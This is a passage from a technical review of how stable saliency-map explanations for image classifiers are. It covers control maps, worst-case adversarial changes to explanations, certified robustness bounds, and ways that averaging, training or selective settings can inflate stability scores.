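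The problem is that guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, not 0. Replacing the AUC with 2 × AUC − 1 corrects this, so the blob scores 0 and the other method scores 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28. Reporting the two parts separately would be better still. Even with the correction, a map that ignores the classifier can score above 0. If a test pools weak and strong noise, the strong noise changes more predictions and also disturbs an edge map more, so the edge map's RBO would help identify changed predictions.

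EigenCAM, which doesn't use the class score, is a practical test of the design. Sarkar and colleagues describe its maps as almost unchanged by noise, which should mean a consistency near 1. Its score, the product of consistency and responsiveness, is about 0.21, so its responsiveness would have to be about 0.21 too, far worse than guessing. A classifier trained on the RBO should do no worse than about 0.5, so the description and the score are inconsistent.

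A second experiment varied the strength of the damage on ResNet50. At the lowest level, EigenCAM scored highest for every kind of damage except deliberate attacks, with scores from 0.640 to 0.755, compared with at most 0.436 for Grad-CAM++. Sarkar and colleagues explain that weak damage rarely changes the prediction, so consistency dominates. But a product of 0.755 requires responsiveness of at least 0.755, which is surprising for a method they call insensitive to the class. The reported results also contain errors. Those for medium and high damage are identical for every method, and Poisson noise has results at three levels although the study lists no adjustable strength for it. The change in EigenCAM's rank is therefore weak evidence.

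### Control maps to run each time

A tester can judge how informative a score is by running the same test on uninformative maps. The heart study by Karimov and colleagues is a good example. They trained a separate network for each of four regions of the heart to recognise tetralogy of Fallot, a congenital heart defect, from CT scans of 84 children. The Grad-CAM maps had only 4×4 cells, which the software enlarged 28-fold. Because the preprocessing had centred each image on the heart, a map could look anatomically plausible just by highlighting the middle.

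They made two control maps with the same spatial structure as the real ones. The first was a centred blob, as wide as a typical highlighted area. The second was random 4×4 noise, enlarged in the same way, with results averaged over ten draws. They then ran deletion and insertion tests on all the maps, which gave eight comparisons with each control.

| Grad-CAM compared with | Significantly better | No clear difference | Significantly worse |
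|---|---|---|---|
| Centred blob | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise on the same grid | 2 | 4 | 2 |

If Karimov and colleagues had used only the blob, the maps would have looked informative, but the noise control showed that Grad-CAM did not rank image regions reliably better than chance. Grad-CAM had passed both the weight and the label randomisation tests on the same data, so its maps depended on the classifier but did not reliably identify the areas the classifier used. One likely reason is the coarse grid. Each cell covers about a quarter of the region's width and height, which is larger than the hole in an infant's heart that one of the networks was meant to detect.

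These controls measured faithfulness, but the same idea works for stability. The tester scores each control on the same image pairs as the real maps, with the same alignment and similarity measures, and uses the trained classifier's predictions to decide which pairs to keep.

| Control | How to make it | What its stability score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Centred blob | Use one fixed blob, as wide as the real highlights, for every image | What a map can score without using the image or the classifier |
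| Smoothed noise | Draw new noise for each map, on the real map's grid, and enlarge it in the same way | What two unrelated maps of the same smoothness score |
| Edge map | Run an edge detector on each image and average the result over the real map's grid | What a map can score from the image alone |
| Randomised classifier | Apply the same attribution method to the network with random weights, using the same weights for both images | How much of the score comes from the method and architecture, without any training |

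For Grad-CAM, the noise control should also go through the ReLU step, so that it has about as many blank cells as the real maps. Maps from the randomised classifier should be computed for the same class as maps from the trained one.

A good map doesn't have to be more stable than the blob or the edge map. Both can be more stable than any faithful explanation, because they don't change when the classifier starts to use different evidence. If Grad-CAM scores 0.85 and the edge map scores 0.90, the 0.85 is not evidence either way about whether the Grad-CAM map reflects the classifier. Deletion and insertion tests on the same maps and controls are more informative. If Grad-CAM clearly beats all the controls on those tests, its stability is worth having. If it only matches noise on the same grid, a high stability score means that the map is consistently uninformative.

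## Random changes and worst-case changes

Averaging the change in a saliency map over 50 noisy copies of an image shows how the map behaves under typical noise. The average doesn't reliably indicate the largest change that a nearby image could cause. Even the largest of the 50 changes, which is the max-sensitivity score, can be much smaller than that true maximum.

### Why random noise misses the worst image

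A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so it can change in that many independent directions. Suppose its saliency map is sensitive to only one direction, meaning one particular pattern of small pixel changes. A deliberate change can follow that pattern exactly. Random noise of the same total length spreads over all directions, and typically only 1/√150,528, or 1/388, of its length falls along the sensitive one. If the deliberate change moves the map by 1, the noise moves it by about 0.003. Testing more noisy copies of the image hardly helps, because the chance that a random change has even a tenth of its length along the sensitive direction is below 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

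Rotations and shifts are easier to search because they have few settings. A tester can try every tenth of a degree from −5 to 5 with 101 images and come close to finding the worst rotation. An average over a few random angles can miss that rotation because a classifier's output can drop suddenly between neighbouring positions, as Azulay and Weiss found for shifts.

### Changing the map while the prediction stays

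In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) compared random image changes with changes optimized to disturb the saliency map. They tested maps from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet classified correctly. The changes were too faint to notice, the predicted class stayed the same, and the confidence did not change significantly. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the highlight in all three maps moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

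The chosen changes disturbed the maps far more than random changes of the same strength. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb. Random changes also greatly reduced top-pixel overlap. When each colour value moved up or down by 8, the maps before and after shared less than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels on average. But the maps kept their overall shape, which fits Kamath and colleagues' finding that many top pixels move only a short distance under noise. Ghorbani and colleagues found that how far a map's centre of mass moved matched people's impression of the change better than top-pixel overlap or rank correlation did.

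Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered photographs to make their saliency maps resemble a target chosen in advance. For each of six attribution methods, they altered 100 ImageNet photographs so that VGG16's map for one matched its map for another. A photograph of a dog, for example, received the map of a cat. The alterations were hardly visible, every predicted class stayed the same, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. They got comparable results with three other networks and on CIFAR-10.

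Guided Backpropagation, one of the six methods, had the best scores in Tětková and Hansen's tests of ordinary rotations, scaling and shifts, but its high average stability under those changes did not protect it from a deliberately chosen change. Grad-CAM was not among the six, but a later study of chest X-rays, described below, included it.

### How curvature lets the map change

Dombrowski and colleagues explain their result for plain gradient maps through the geometry of the classifier's output:

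1. All images that receive the same class score form a surface, much as points at the same height form a contour line on a hiking map.
2. The gradient at any image is perpendicular to this surface.
3. Moving along the surface leaves the class score unchanged.
4. Where the surface curves strongly, its perpendicular turns quickly, so a short step along it produces a very different gradient map.

For example, if the contour in two dimensions is a circle with a radius of 10, moving 0.1 along it turns the gradient, which is perpendicular to the contour, by 0.6 degrees. If the radius is 0.1, the same move turns the gradient by 57 degrees, and the cosine similarity between the gradients at the start and end falls to 0.54.

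Curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the surface best at a point. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the gradient map can't change by more than the strongest curvature nearby multiplied by the distance travelled along the surface. With each map $e$ scaled to a length of 1,

$$\|e(p) - e(q)\|_2 \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,q) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p,q),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are two images with the same class score, $d(p,q)$ is the shortest distance between them along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood. On the small circle, the curvature is 10 and the distance 0.1, so the bound is 1. The actual distance between the two gradients is 0.96.

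The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $\beta$ describes the network's activation function, the step between layers that is usually a ReLU. The bound applies to networks that use softplus, a rounded version of ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right).$$

The jump in a ReLU's slope at zero puts kinks in the surface. Between $z = -0.1$ and $z = 0.1$, the slope of softplus rises from 0.27 to 0.73 if $\beta$ is 10, but only from 0.48 to 0.52 if $\beta$ is 1. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lowers the curvature and the bound. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound grows without limit, so the bound gives no guarantee for an ordinary ReLU network. The bound also allows a large change in the saliency map between two images that look almost identical if they are far apart along a winding surface.

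The theorem suggests a repair. Dombrowski and colleagues left the classifier unchanged but computed the map from a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU and a $\beta$ of about 1. This recovered much of the original map from a manipulated image, and searches aimed directly at the smoothed map were much less successful. However, the map now describes a smoother network than the one that made the prediction.

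Curvature explains how the map can change, but the search must also find directions that do not change the prediction. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction in which the map changes fastest with the direction in which the class score changes fastest, and concluded that the two can be perpendicular. They also stressed that such results do not show that the attribution method is broken. A plain gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, and that sensitivity changes abruptly between them.

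### Changing the prediction while the map stays

In the opposite failure, the prediction changes completely but the map still looks familiar, which makes the failure harder for a user to notice. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested both failures on chest X-rays in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*. They trained two networks to detect five findings, including fluid around the lungs, and tested seven attribution methods on 202 X-rays.

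In one experiment, they searched for faint changes that reversed the prediction but kept the map close to the original. In the other, they kept the prediction and pulled the map towards a square in the top right corner. They measured the quality of the predictions by AUC. The results for Grad-CAM were:

| Experiment | Network | AUC before | AUC after | SSIM with the original map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
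| Reverse the prediction, keep the map | ResNet-152 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Reverse the prediction, keep the map | DenseNet-121 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Keep the prediction, move the map | ResNet-152 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Keep the prediction, move the map | DenseNet-121 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

An AUC of 0.05 means the network now ranks nearly every X-ray with the finding below those without it. Across all seven methods, the AUC fell to between 0.01 and 0.05 while the SSIM stayed between 0.76 and 0.88. In one example, the predicted probability of atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, dropped from 67.1% to 2% while the highlighted regions stayed similar.

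An SSIM of 0.76 is weak evidence by itself that a map stayed stable, since unrelated smooth maps can score about 0.8. But Grad-CAM's SSIM fell to 0.32 when the search moved the map, so the measure was sensitive to changes in these maps. A stability test with a fixed target class would give the images with reversed predictions a good score, and a test that drops images whose predictions change would show the problem only in the share of images kept.

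Zhang and colleagues also used three networks of their own to alter X-rays, then fed them to a commercial prototype without access to its design or weights. The prototype's AUC fell by 8.6%, while the SSIM between its maps stayed above 0.88 on all four findings tested. The effect was much smaller than on their own networks, but it shows that an attacker does not need to have the target model.

They summarise each experiment with a prediction-saliency correlation, the Pearson correlation between how much the prediction changes and how much the map changes. It was at most 0.26 when they reversed the prediction and 0.13 when they moved the map. These low values add little to the table, because each experiment deliberately holds either the map or the prediction nearly constant, and a quantity that barely varies will usually correlate weakly with anything else.

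Two radiologists then tried to pick the altered X-ray in each of 270 pairs. One was right 63 times and the other 121 times. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the changes are hard to spot, but guessing would give about 135 correct answers, and 63 is much too low for guessing. Unless that radiologist left many pairs unanswered, he or she probably saw a difference and often mistook the altered image for the original.

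### Natural and deliberate changes in medical images

Zhang and colleagues tested only deliberate changes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues also tested natural corruptions. Their datasets contain chest X-rays of children, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions. They trained four convolutional networks and four transformers on each dataset. They applied eight attribution methods to the convolutional networks and two others to the transformers.

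The study applied three natural corruptions to every test image: reduced contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise. For the deliberate changes, it used 100 images per method and searched for a version of each that lowered the importance of the original map's top pixels without changing the predicted class. No pixel value could change by more than 2/255 of the full range.

They compared the maps by L2 distance, SSIM and a measure of their own, convolution density agreement, which is meant to count nearby highlights as similar. It averages each map over windows of 3×3 pixels and scales the result to sum to 1. If $D_a$ and $D_b$ are the two resulting maps, the agreement is

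$$\rho = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(D_a \,\|\, D_b),$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

Averaging over 3×3 windows tolerates only small shifts. If a map's only bright pixel moves by one pixel, the windows around its old and new positions share six of nine pixels, and $\rho$ is 0.67. After a move of two pixels $\rho$ is 0.33, and after three or more it is 0, even if the pixel moves across the whole image. For Grad-CAM, whose cells may be 32 pixels wide, averaging over three pixels makes almost no difference.

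By contrast, widely spread maps can have a high $\rho$ even when they are unrelated, because they overlap by chance. If half the pixels in each of two unrelated maps are zero and the rest follow an exponential distribution, $\rho$ is about 0.9. Chance overlap may be why plain gradients scored well on $\rho$ and badly on SSIM. Repetto and colleagues take the difference to mean that the maps keep their overall structure, but they don't report what unrelated maps would score.

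The table averages their results for skin lesions over the four networks of each type. For natural changes, it also averages over the three corruptions. FinerCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that compares the target class with similar classes. AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers, and LibraGrad corrects gradient flow through them.

| Method | $\rho$, natural | $\rho$, deliberate | SSIM, natural | SSIM, deliberate |
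|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| FinerCAM | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Plain gradients | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Input × Gradients | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| AttnLRP (transformers) | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
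| LibraGrad (transformers) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

For convolutional networks, Grad-CAM++ was the most stable method under natural corruption by both measures, but SmoothGrad was the most stable under deliberate changes. Grad-CAM and its two variants lost the most stability between the two conditions, so their high stability under ordinary noise, which FASS also found for Grad-CAM, is a poor predictor of their worst-case stability. For transformers, LibraGrad led on $\rho$ under natural corruption, and AttnLRP led for every other combination of measure and condition.

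Results on the other two datasets were similar. SmoothGrad again scored best on both measures under deliberate changes, and Grad-CAM++ scored best on $\rho$ under natural ones. On the chest X-rays, however, SmoothGrad also had a slightly higher SSIM than Grad-CAM++ under natural corruption (0.74 versus 0.70). Repetto and colleagues also found SmoothGrad better than Grad-CAM++ under natural corruption when measured by L2 distance. The L2 comparison is doubtful because a broad highlight has more large values than a sparse map, so the same relative change produces a larger distance.

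The scores for natural and deliberate changes aren't directly comparable. The natural changes were much stronger, which is probably why SmoothGrad and AttnLRP scored higher under deliberate changes. JPEG compression lowered ResNet50's accuracy on skin lesions from 91% to 77%, so at least 14% of its predictions changed. Repetto and colleagues don't describe removing the images whose predictions changed, so some of the scores for natural changes come from comparing maps for different classes, whereas the deliberate changes always kept the predicted class the same.

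SmoothGrad's lead under deliberate changes is also uncertain. A search can prove that an image with a badly changed map exists by finding one, but it may fail only because it was too weak. SmoothGrad makes the search harder because it averages over random noise.

### Certified limits on how much a map can change

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every image within a given distance (usually L2), including those that no search has found.

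*Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (2023) introduced a robustness certificate for CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM. The certificate does not cover Grad-CAM itself. It works well only for small networks, and even then it takes about a minute per image.

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, sought a guarantee for much larger networks. They replace the map with an average $h(x)$ of the maps for many points drawn evenly from a ball of radius $r$ around the image. A nearby image has its own ball, and where the two balls overlap, both averages use the same points. Only the parts outside the overlap can make the averages differ, so the averaged map can't move by more than

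$$A = M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S},$$

where $M$ is the greatest length a single map can have, $V_S$ is the volume of a ball, and $V_U$ is the volume that lies in exactly one of the two balls. This works for gradient-based methods whose values have an upper limit, such as Integrated Gradients. From $A$, Wang and Kong derive a lower limit on the cosine similarity between the two averaged maps:

$$T = \frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2 + A^2}}.$$

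The reported limits are 0.30 to 0.64 for image distances of 0.5 to 1 on handwritten digits, and 0.17 to 0.30 for distances of 0.5 to 2 on ImageNet.

The formula for $T$ contains an error. It gives the similarity when the averaged map moves at right angles to its original direction, but a move that also shortens the map can turn it further. For example, suppose an image has one pixel and the class score is $-|x|$, so the gradient is 1 below zero and −1 above it. With $r = 1$, the averaged gradient is 0.5 at $x = -0.5$ and −0.5 at $x = 0.5$. The cosine similarity is therefore −1, although the formula's lower bound is 0.45.

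The correct limit is $\sqrt{1 - A^2/\|h(x)\|^2}$ if $A$ is smaller than $\|h(x)\|$. If $A$ is larger, the map may reverse completely and there is no useful limit. $A is larger whenever $T$ is below 0.71, and all the published values of $T$ are below 0.65, so this argument provides no guarantee for them. Wang and Kong also attacked 200,000 images for each setting they checked on the digits and found no violation. This search is evidence of stability but doesn't certify it.

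Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels, and their approach works with any attribution method, including Grad-CAM:

1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, and compute a map for each.
2. In each map, mark the top $K$% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
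3. Certify a pixel if it receives the same mark in more than a share $\tau$ of the noisy copies. Otherwise, give no guarantee for it.

A certified pixel keeps its mark for every image within a distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and $\tau$ is 0.75, $R$ is 0.17. Since the procedure estimates the shares from a finite sample, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. It also applies only to the voted map, not to the map from a single run of Grad-CAM.

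Anani and colleagues applied this to 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers. The share of certified pixels measures only stability, so a map that always showed the same blob in the centre would score 100%. They therefore also tested whether the certified pixels lie on the right object and whether removing them lowers the classifier's confidence. LRP and RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output, gave the best balance of the three measures.

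The distances in these certificates are small. A change with an L2 length of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, alters each colour value by a third of a step on a 256-level scale. The deliberate changes in Repetto and colleagues' test could have a length of up to 3.

An L2 certificate doesn't cover a small rotation either. Even if a picture is very smooth, with brightness rising by 0.01 per pixel from left to right, rotating it by 1 degree changes it by an L2 distance of about 4.4. A detailed picture changes much more. A larger radius would not solve the problem, because the certificate guarantees that important pixels stay where they are, while the map should rotate with the image. A useful certificate for rotations would have to limit the angle and align the maps before comparing them.

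### When the average is enough

The average score over random changes is enough when nobody chooses the changes and a single bad map does little harm. For example, a researcher who wants to know which attribution method is most stable under scanner noise can average over realistic noise. Searching for the worst image would probably measure something else, as the reversed rankings in Repetto and colleagues' results suggest.

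If even a rare failure would be harmful, as when a doctor uses the map to choose where to take a biopsy, the tester should also estimate how often maps fail. If 3,000 independently chosen images produce no failures, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This limit holds only for images and changes like those in the test, and it doesn't show how severe a failure could be.

A worst-case test is necessary when someone can alter the image and would gain from a misleading map or prediction. For example, an insurance claimant might alter a photograph of a damaged car, or a company might alter the test images it supplies for an audit of its own classifier. The company could also alter the classifier itself to shape the maps. In these cases, the tester should search for the worst image with several methods and report how large a change each search allowed and how long it ran. For rotations,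 shifts and scaling, testing a fine grid over the allowed range is usually feasible, and it is worth doing even when no one has a motive to deceive.

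## Raising the score by averaging, training or selective reporting

A stability score can rise without the explanations getting better. A developer can raise it by averaging many maps into one, training the classifier until its maps agree, or publishing only the settings in which the maps agreed. Averaging and training sometimes improve the explanations too, so a tester has to find out what produced the higher score.

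### How averaging raises stability

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. This suppresses speckle much as Grad-CAM's coarse grid does, but by averaging over copies instead of neighbouring pixels. If the pattern that all copies share has variance $s$, and the speckle, which changes completely from copy to copy, has variance $v$, then averaging $n$ copies gives the maps of an image and its slightly altered version a correlation of

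$$r = \frac{s}{s + v/n}.$$

If the speckle has nine times the variance of the pattern, the correlation is 0.10 for single maps, 0.53 for averages of 10, 0.85 for averages of 50 and 0.96 for averages of 200. The formula holds for any pattern, whether it is the evidence the classifier used or outlines that would also appear in the map of an untrained network.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that averaging can make different classifiers' saliency maps look more alike. They compared an ordinary ResNet50 with a version trained to resist adversarial changes, using 1,735 photographs that both networks classified correctly. As they raised the number of noisy copies to 800, the ordinary network's SmoothGrad map became up to 1.4 times as similar, by SSIM, to the other network's plain gradient map. Some of this agreement could be correct, since both networks may use the same parts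 of a photograph, but anyone comparing the networks through these maps would see less of how they differ.

### Whether averaging makes a map more faithful

As an example, suppose an image has a single pixel, whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. The class score is 0 up to a brightness of 0.5, rises steeply to reach 1 at a brightness of 0.6, and stays at 1 for brighter values. The table gives the plain gradient and the SmoothGrad value for two noise strengths $\sigma$.

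| Brightness | Class score | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.15 | SmoothGrad, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.40 |

When the brightness rises from 0.55 to 0.65, the plain gradient drops from 10 to 0, although the pixel now contributes the full score. With moderate noise, SmoothGrad changes only from 2.6 to 2.1, and both values are well above the 0.19 it gives at a brightness of 0.20, where the pixel contributes nothing. With strong noise, SmoothGrad gives about the same value at all three brightness levels, which makes the map almost perfectly stable but nearly useless.

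This helps to reconcile two results that seem to conflict. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) describe a trade-off between stability and fidelity. They proved that as $\sigma$ grows, an upper bound on how much the map depends on the training data falls, while an upper bound on its distance from the plain gradient map rises in proportion to $\sigma$, and their experiments on image datasets showed the same trade-off. But by stability they mean that the map changes little when the network is trained on different data, not when the image is altered, and by fidelity they mean closeness to the plain gradient map. At a brightness of 0.65, moving away from the plain gradient makes the map more informative.

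Yeh and colleagues judged fidelity by the classifier's output instead, and in most of their tests moderate smoothing improved both fidelity and max-sensitivity. Subhash and colleagues review evidence that averaging over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness, and also that it is guaranteed to increase faithfulness under some assumptions.

Averaging does the most damage when the network depends on fine detail. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, and that methods such as Grad-CAM get smoother maps by explaining a simplified substitute for the network. SmoothGrad had low fidelity in tests by Kiourti and colleagues, which also shows that its stable maps are not necessarily faithful. Testers should therefore measure faithfulness and stability with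 the same noise strength and number of copies.

### Averaging over rotated and flipped copies

Oh, Jung and colleagues, in *EVET*, average over geometric transformations instead of noise. Their method works with any attribution method and has four steps:

1. Make seven copies of the image: one flipped, one scaled by 0.9, one rotated by 10 degrees, one sheared, and the last three again after a flip. Compute a map for each and undo the transformation on it.
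2. Multiply the original image by each map, so that unimportant areas turn black, and record the class probability for the result.
3. Discard any map whose probability is no more than 99% of the one obtained with the original image's map.
4. Average the remaining maps, weighted by their probabilities, and push pixels on which the maps agree towards 0 or 1.

Averaging over a transformation can guarantee a perfect score for that transformation. Let $F$ be a horizontal flip, and take a simplified version that averages only the original map and the unflipped map of the flipped image:

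$$\bar e(x) = \tfrac12\big[e(x) + F e(Fx)\big].$$

For the flipped image, the same rule gives

$$\bar e(Fx) = \tfrac12\big[e(Fx) + F e(x)\big] = F\bar e(x).$$

For any $e$, the new map is exactly the old one flipped. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog by its head in one picture and by its tail in the mirror image. The averaged map passes the flip test, but it marks both parts in both pictures and so describes neither prediction correctly.

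Oh and colleagues measured stability with an index from 0 to 1, equal to 1 minus the root mean square difference between the aligned maps. Their averaging raised the index both for the transformations it used and for others. The gain on the others is better evidence because the guarantee doesn't cover them. But the index has a narrow useful range. Before any averaging, Grad-CAM scored 0.909 and plain gradients 0.879, while two 14×14 maps that each had one bright cell, in different places, would score 0.90.

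They also report better faithfulness, measured mainly by the average drop, which is the percentage by which the class probability falls when the image is multiplied by its map. On ImageNet, the drop for Grad-CAM shrank from 27.8% to 20.4%. The method selects and weights its maps by this same probability, so some improvement was likely in any case. A map with a 1 at every pixel would get a perfect drop of 0 because it would leave the image unchanged. The share of the Grad-CAM map that falls on the labelled object also rose, from 47.5% to 50.0% on the VOC photographs. The method doesn't optimise this share directly, but the share measures agreement with human outlines, not what the classifier used. Deletion and insertion tests on the averaged maps, and on control maps averaged in the same way, would be more convincing.

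### Training the classifier for consistent maps

A developer can also leave the attribution method alone and change the classifier. Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, introduced Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC). During training, each image $x_i$ goes through the network twice, once as it is and once after a random combination of scaling, cropping and flipping, $T_i$. The extra loss for that image is

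$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(e(x_i)),\, e(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(e(x_i)),\, e(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)},$$

where $e$ is the Grad-CAM map, sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is 0.5. The loss falls when the transformed map matches the map of the transformed image, and rises when it resembles the maps of other images in the batch. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus a multiple of this one.

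The comparison with other images is essential. Without it, training found a trivial solution in which the maps spread over the whole picture. These are the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet:

| Training | Accuracy | Share of Grad-CAM map inside the object's box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 54.8% |
| CGC | 74.6% | 71.8% |
| Consistency only, without other images' maps | 74.8% | 39.8% |

The last row is direct evidence that optimising for consistency alone can make maps less informative. An evenly spread map is easy to keep consistent because it has no highlight that could end up in the wrong place.

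With the full loss, consistency on new images improved too. Pillai and colleagues computed the loss on validation images in groups of 32, and it fell from 3.15 to 2.64. The loss would be 3.47 if every pair of maps were equally similar, and about 1.65 if matching maps were identical and non-matching maps did not overlap.

It is less clear whether the classifier now uses different evidence. When Pillai and colleagues used another attribution method, contrastive top-down attention, the share inside the box rose only from 74.8% to 75.5%. Both networks may already have relied on the object, with training mainly changing how Grad-CAM displays this, or the second method may be insensitive to the change. The insertion score for Grad-CAM rose from 0.486 to 0.522, but the two scores come from different networks, and the higher-scoring network may be better at recognising partly restored pictures.

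### Training on a search for evidence

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* criticises CGC for training on maps that may not be faithful, and replaces them with regions found by a search method called LIMA. LIMA divides the image into regions and adds them to a black image one at a time. At each step it picks the region that most improves a score based on the classifier's output, stopping when the visible regions give the original class a probability of 0.7. The training loss then encourages the network to favour the corresponding regions, in the same order, in a transformed copy. The study applied this loss only to images that the network classified correctly and confidently from a small area.

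On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 gave these results:

| Training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.60% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| CGC | 92.60% | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 |
| Search-based | 93.32% | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |

On the larger ViT-L/16, stability rose from 0.15 to 0.23 and accuracy fell by 0.27 percentage points.

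The stability column covers only horizontal flips and uses LIMA, the method the new training is based on. The study trained CGC with a different method, Grad-ECLIP, which is gradient-based and made for transformers, so the table doesn't show whether CGC made Grad-ECLIP maps more consistent. On a separate test of how well the maps locate objects, the new training had a clear advantage with LIMA but only a partial one with Grad-ECLIP.

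The size of LIMA's regions also affects the score. Stability is the IoU of the regions found before and after the flip, with a penalty if together they cover more than two thirds of the picture. The baseline's regions cover 55% of the image on average. Two random regions of that size would have an IoU of 0.38, which the penalty reduces to 0.08. The paper gives the trained network's area as 24%, 31% and 37% in different tables. Random regions of those sizes would score 0.14, 0.18 and 0.23, because they are too small to be penalized. Much of the rise in stability from 0.14 to 0.27 could therefore come from smaller regions rather than better agreement.

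The insertion and deletion scores have a similar problem. LIMA chooses regions using the same kind of output that these tests measure, and the training loss pushes the network to recognise the class from a few visible regions. A network trained this way should do well on insertion even if its maps are no more faithful than before.

The strongest evidence of a real change is in accuracy, which is measured without saliency maps and so can't be affected by the choice of attribution method. Across cropped, rotated, warped and scaled ImageNet pictures, the training raised accuracy by an average of 0.55 percentage points for ResNet50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B. These gains are small, and ConvNeXt-B got slightly worse on crops and rotations. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 0.12 and 0.30 points respectively.

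### Better localisation in brain scans

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested CGC on 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients. They used a ResNet50 to distinguish three types of tumour, and split the data so that no patient had slices in both the training and test sets.

| Measure | Ordinary training | CGC |
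|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Highest point of the map lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumours, but the score improved on only one of the three faithfulness tests, and it got worse on another and stayed the same on the third. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation is not evidence of better faithfulness. Earlier work had shown that a network can distinguish the tumour types in this dataset using information outside the tumour. If a network does that, moving the highlight onto the tumour makes the map look more plausible but makes it less faithful.

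Akter and colleagues did not measure whether the maps became more consistent under transformations, the property that CGC trains for. They used only one random seed, and the differences in the faithfulness tests are no larger than the variation between the five test sets. The study supports measuring each property separately, but it doesn't show that CGC makes maps less faithful.

Other kinds of training can also affect stability. Bansal and colleagues found that after random noise was added, the rank correlation for gradient maps was about 36 times as high in networks trained against adversarial changes as in ordinary networks. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary networks must have averaged below about 0.03. The resistant ResNet50 was also much less accurate, classifying 56.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly compared with 75.6% for the ordinary one, so the more stable maps explain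 a different and worse classifier.

*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) showed that someone can alter a classifier so that it produces chosen maps while its accuracy hardly changes. Checking accuracy alone therefore can't reveal the tampering.

### How the settings can reverse a ranking

Even with the classifier and its maps fixed, a tester can change the result by changing the test's settings, such as the pass mark. Suppose method A's maps have a similarity of 0.75 on every image, while method B's have 0.95 on 60% of the images and 0.55 on the rest. With a pass mark of 0.7, A passes on all images and B on 60%. With a pass mark of 0.8, A passes on none and B still passes on 60%.

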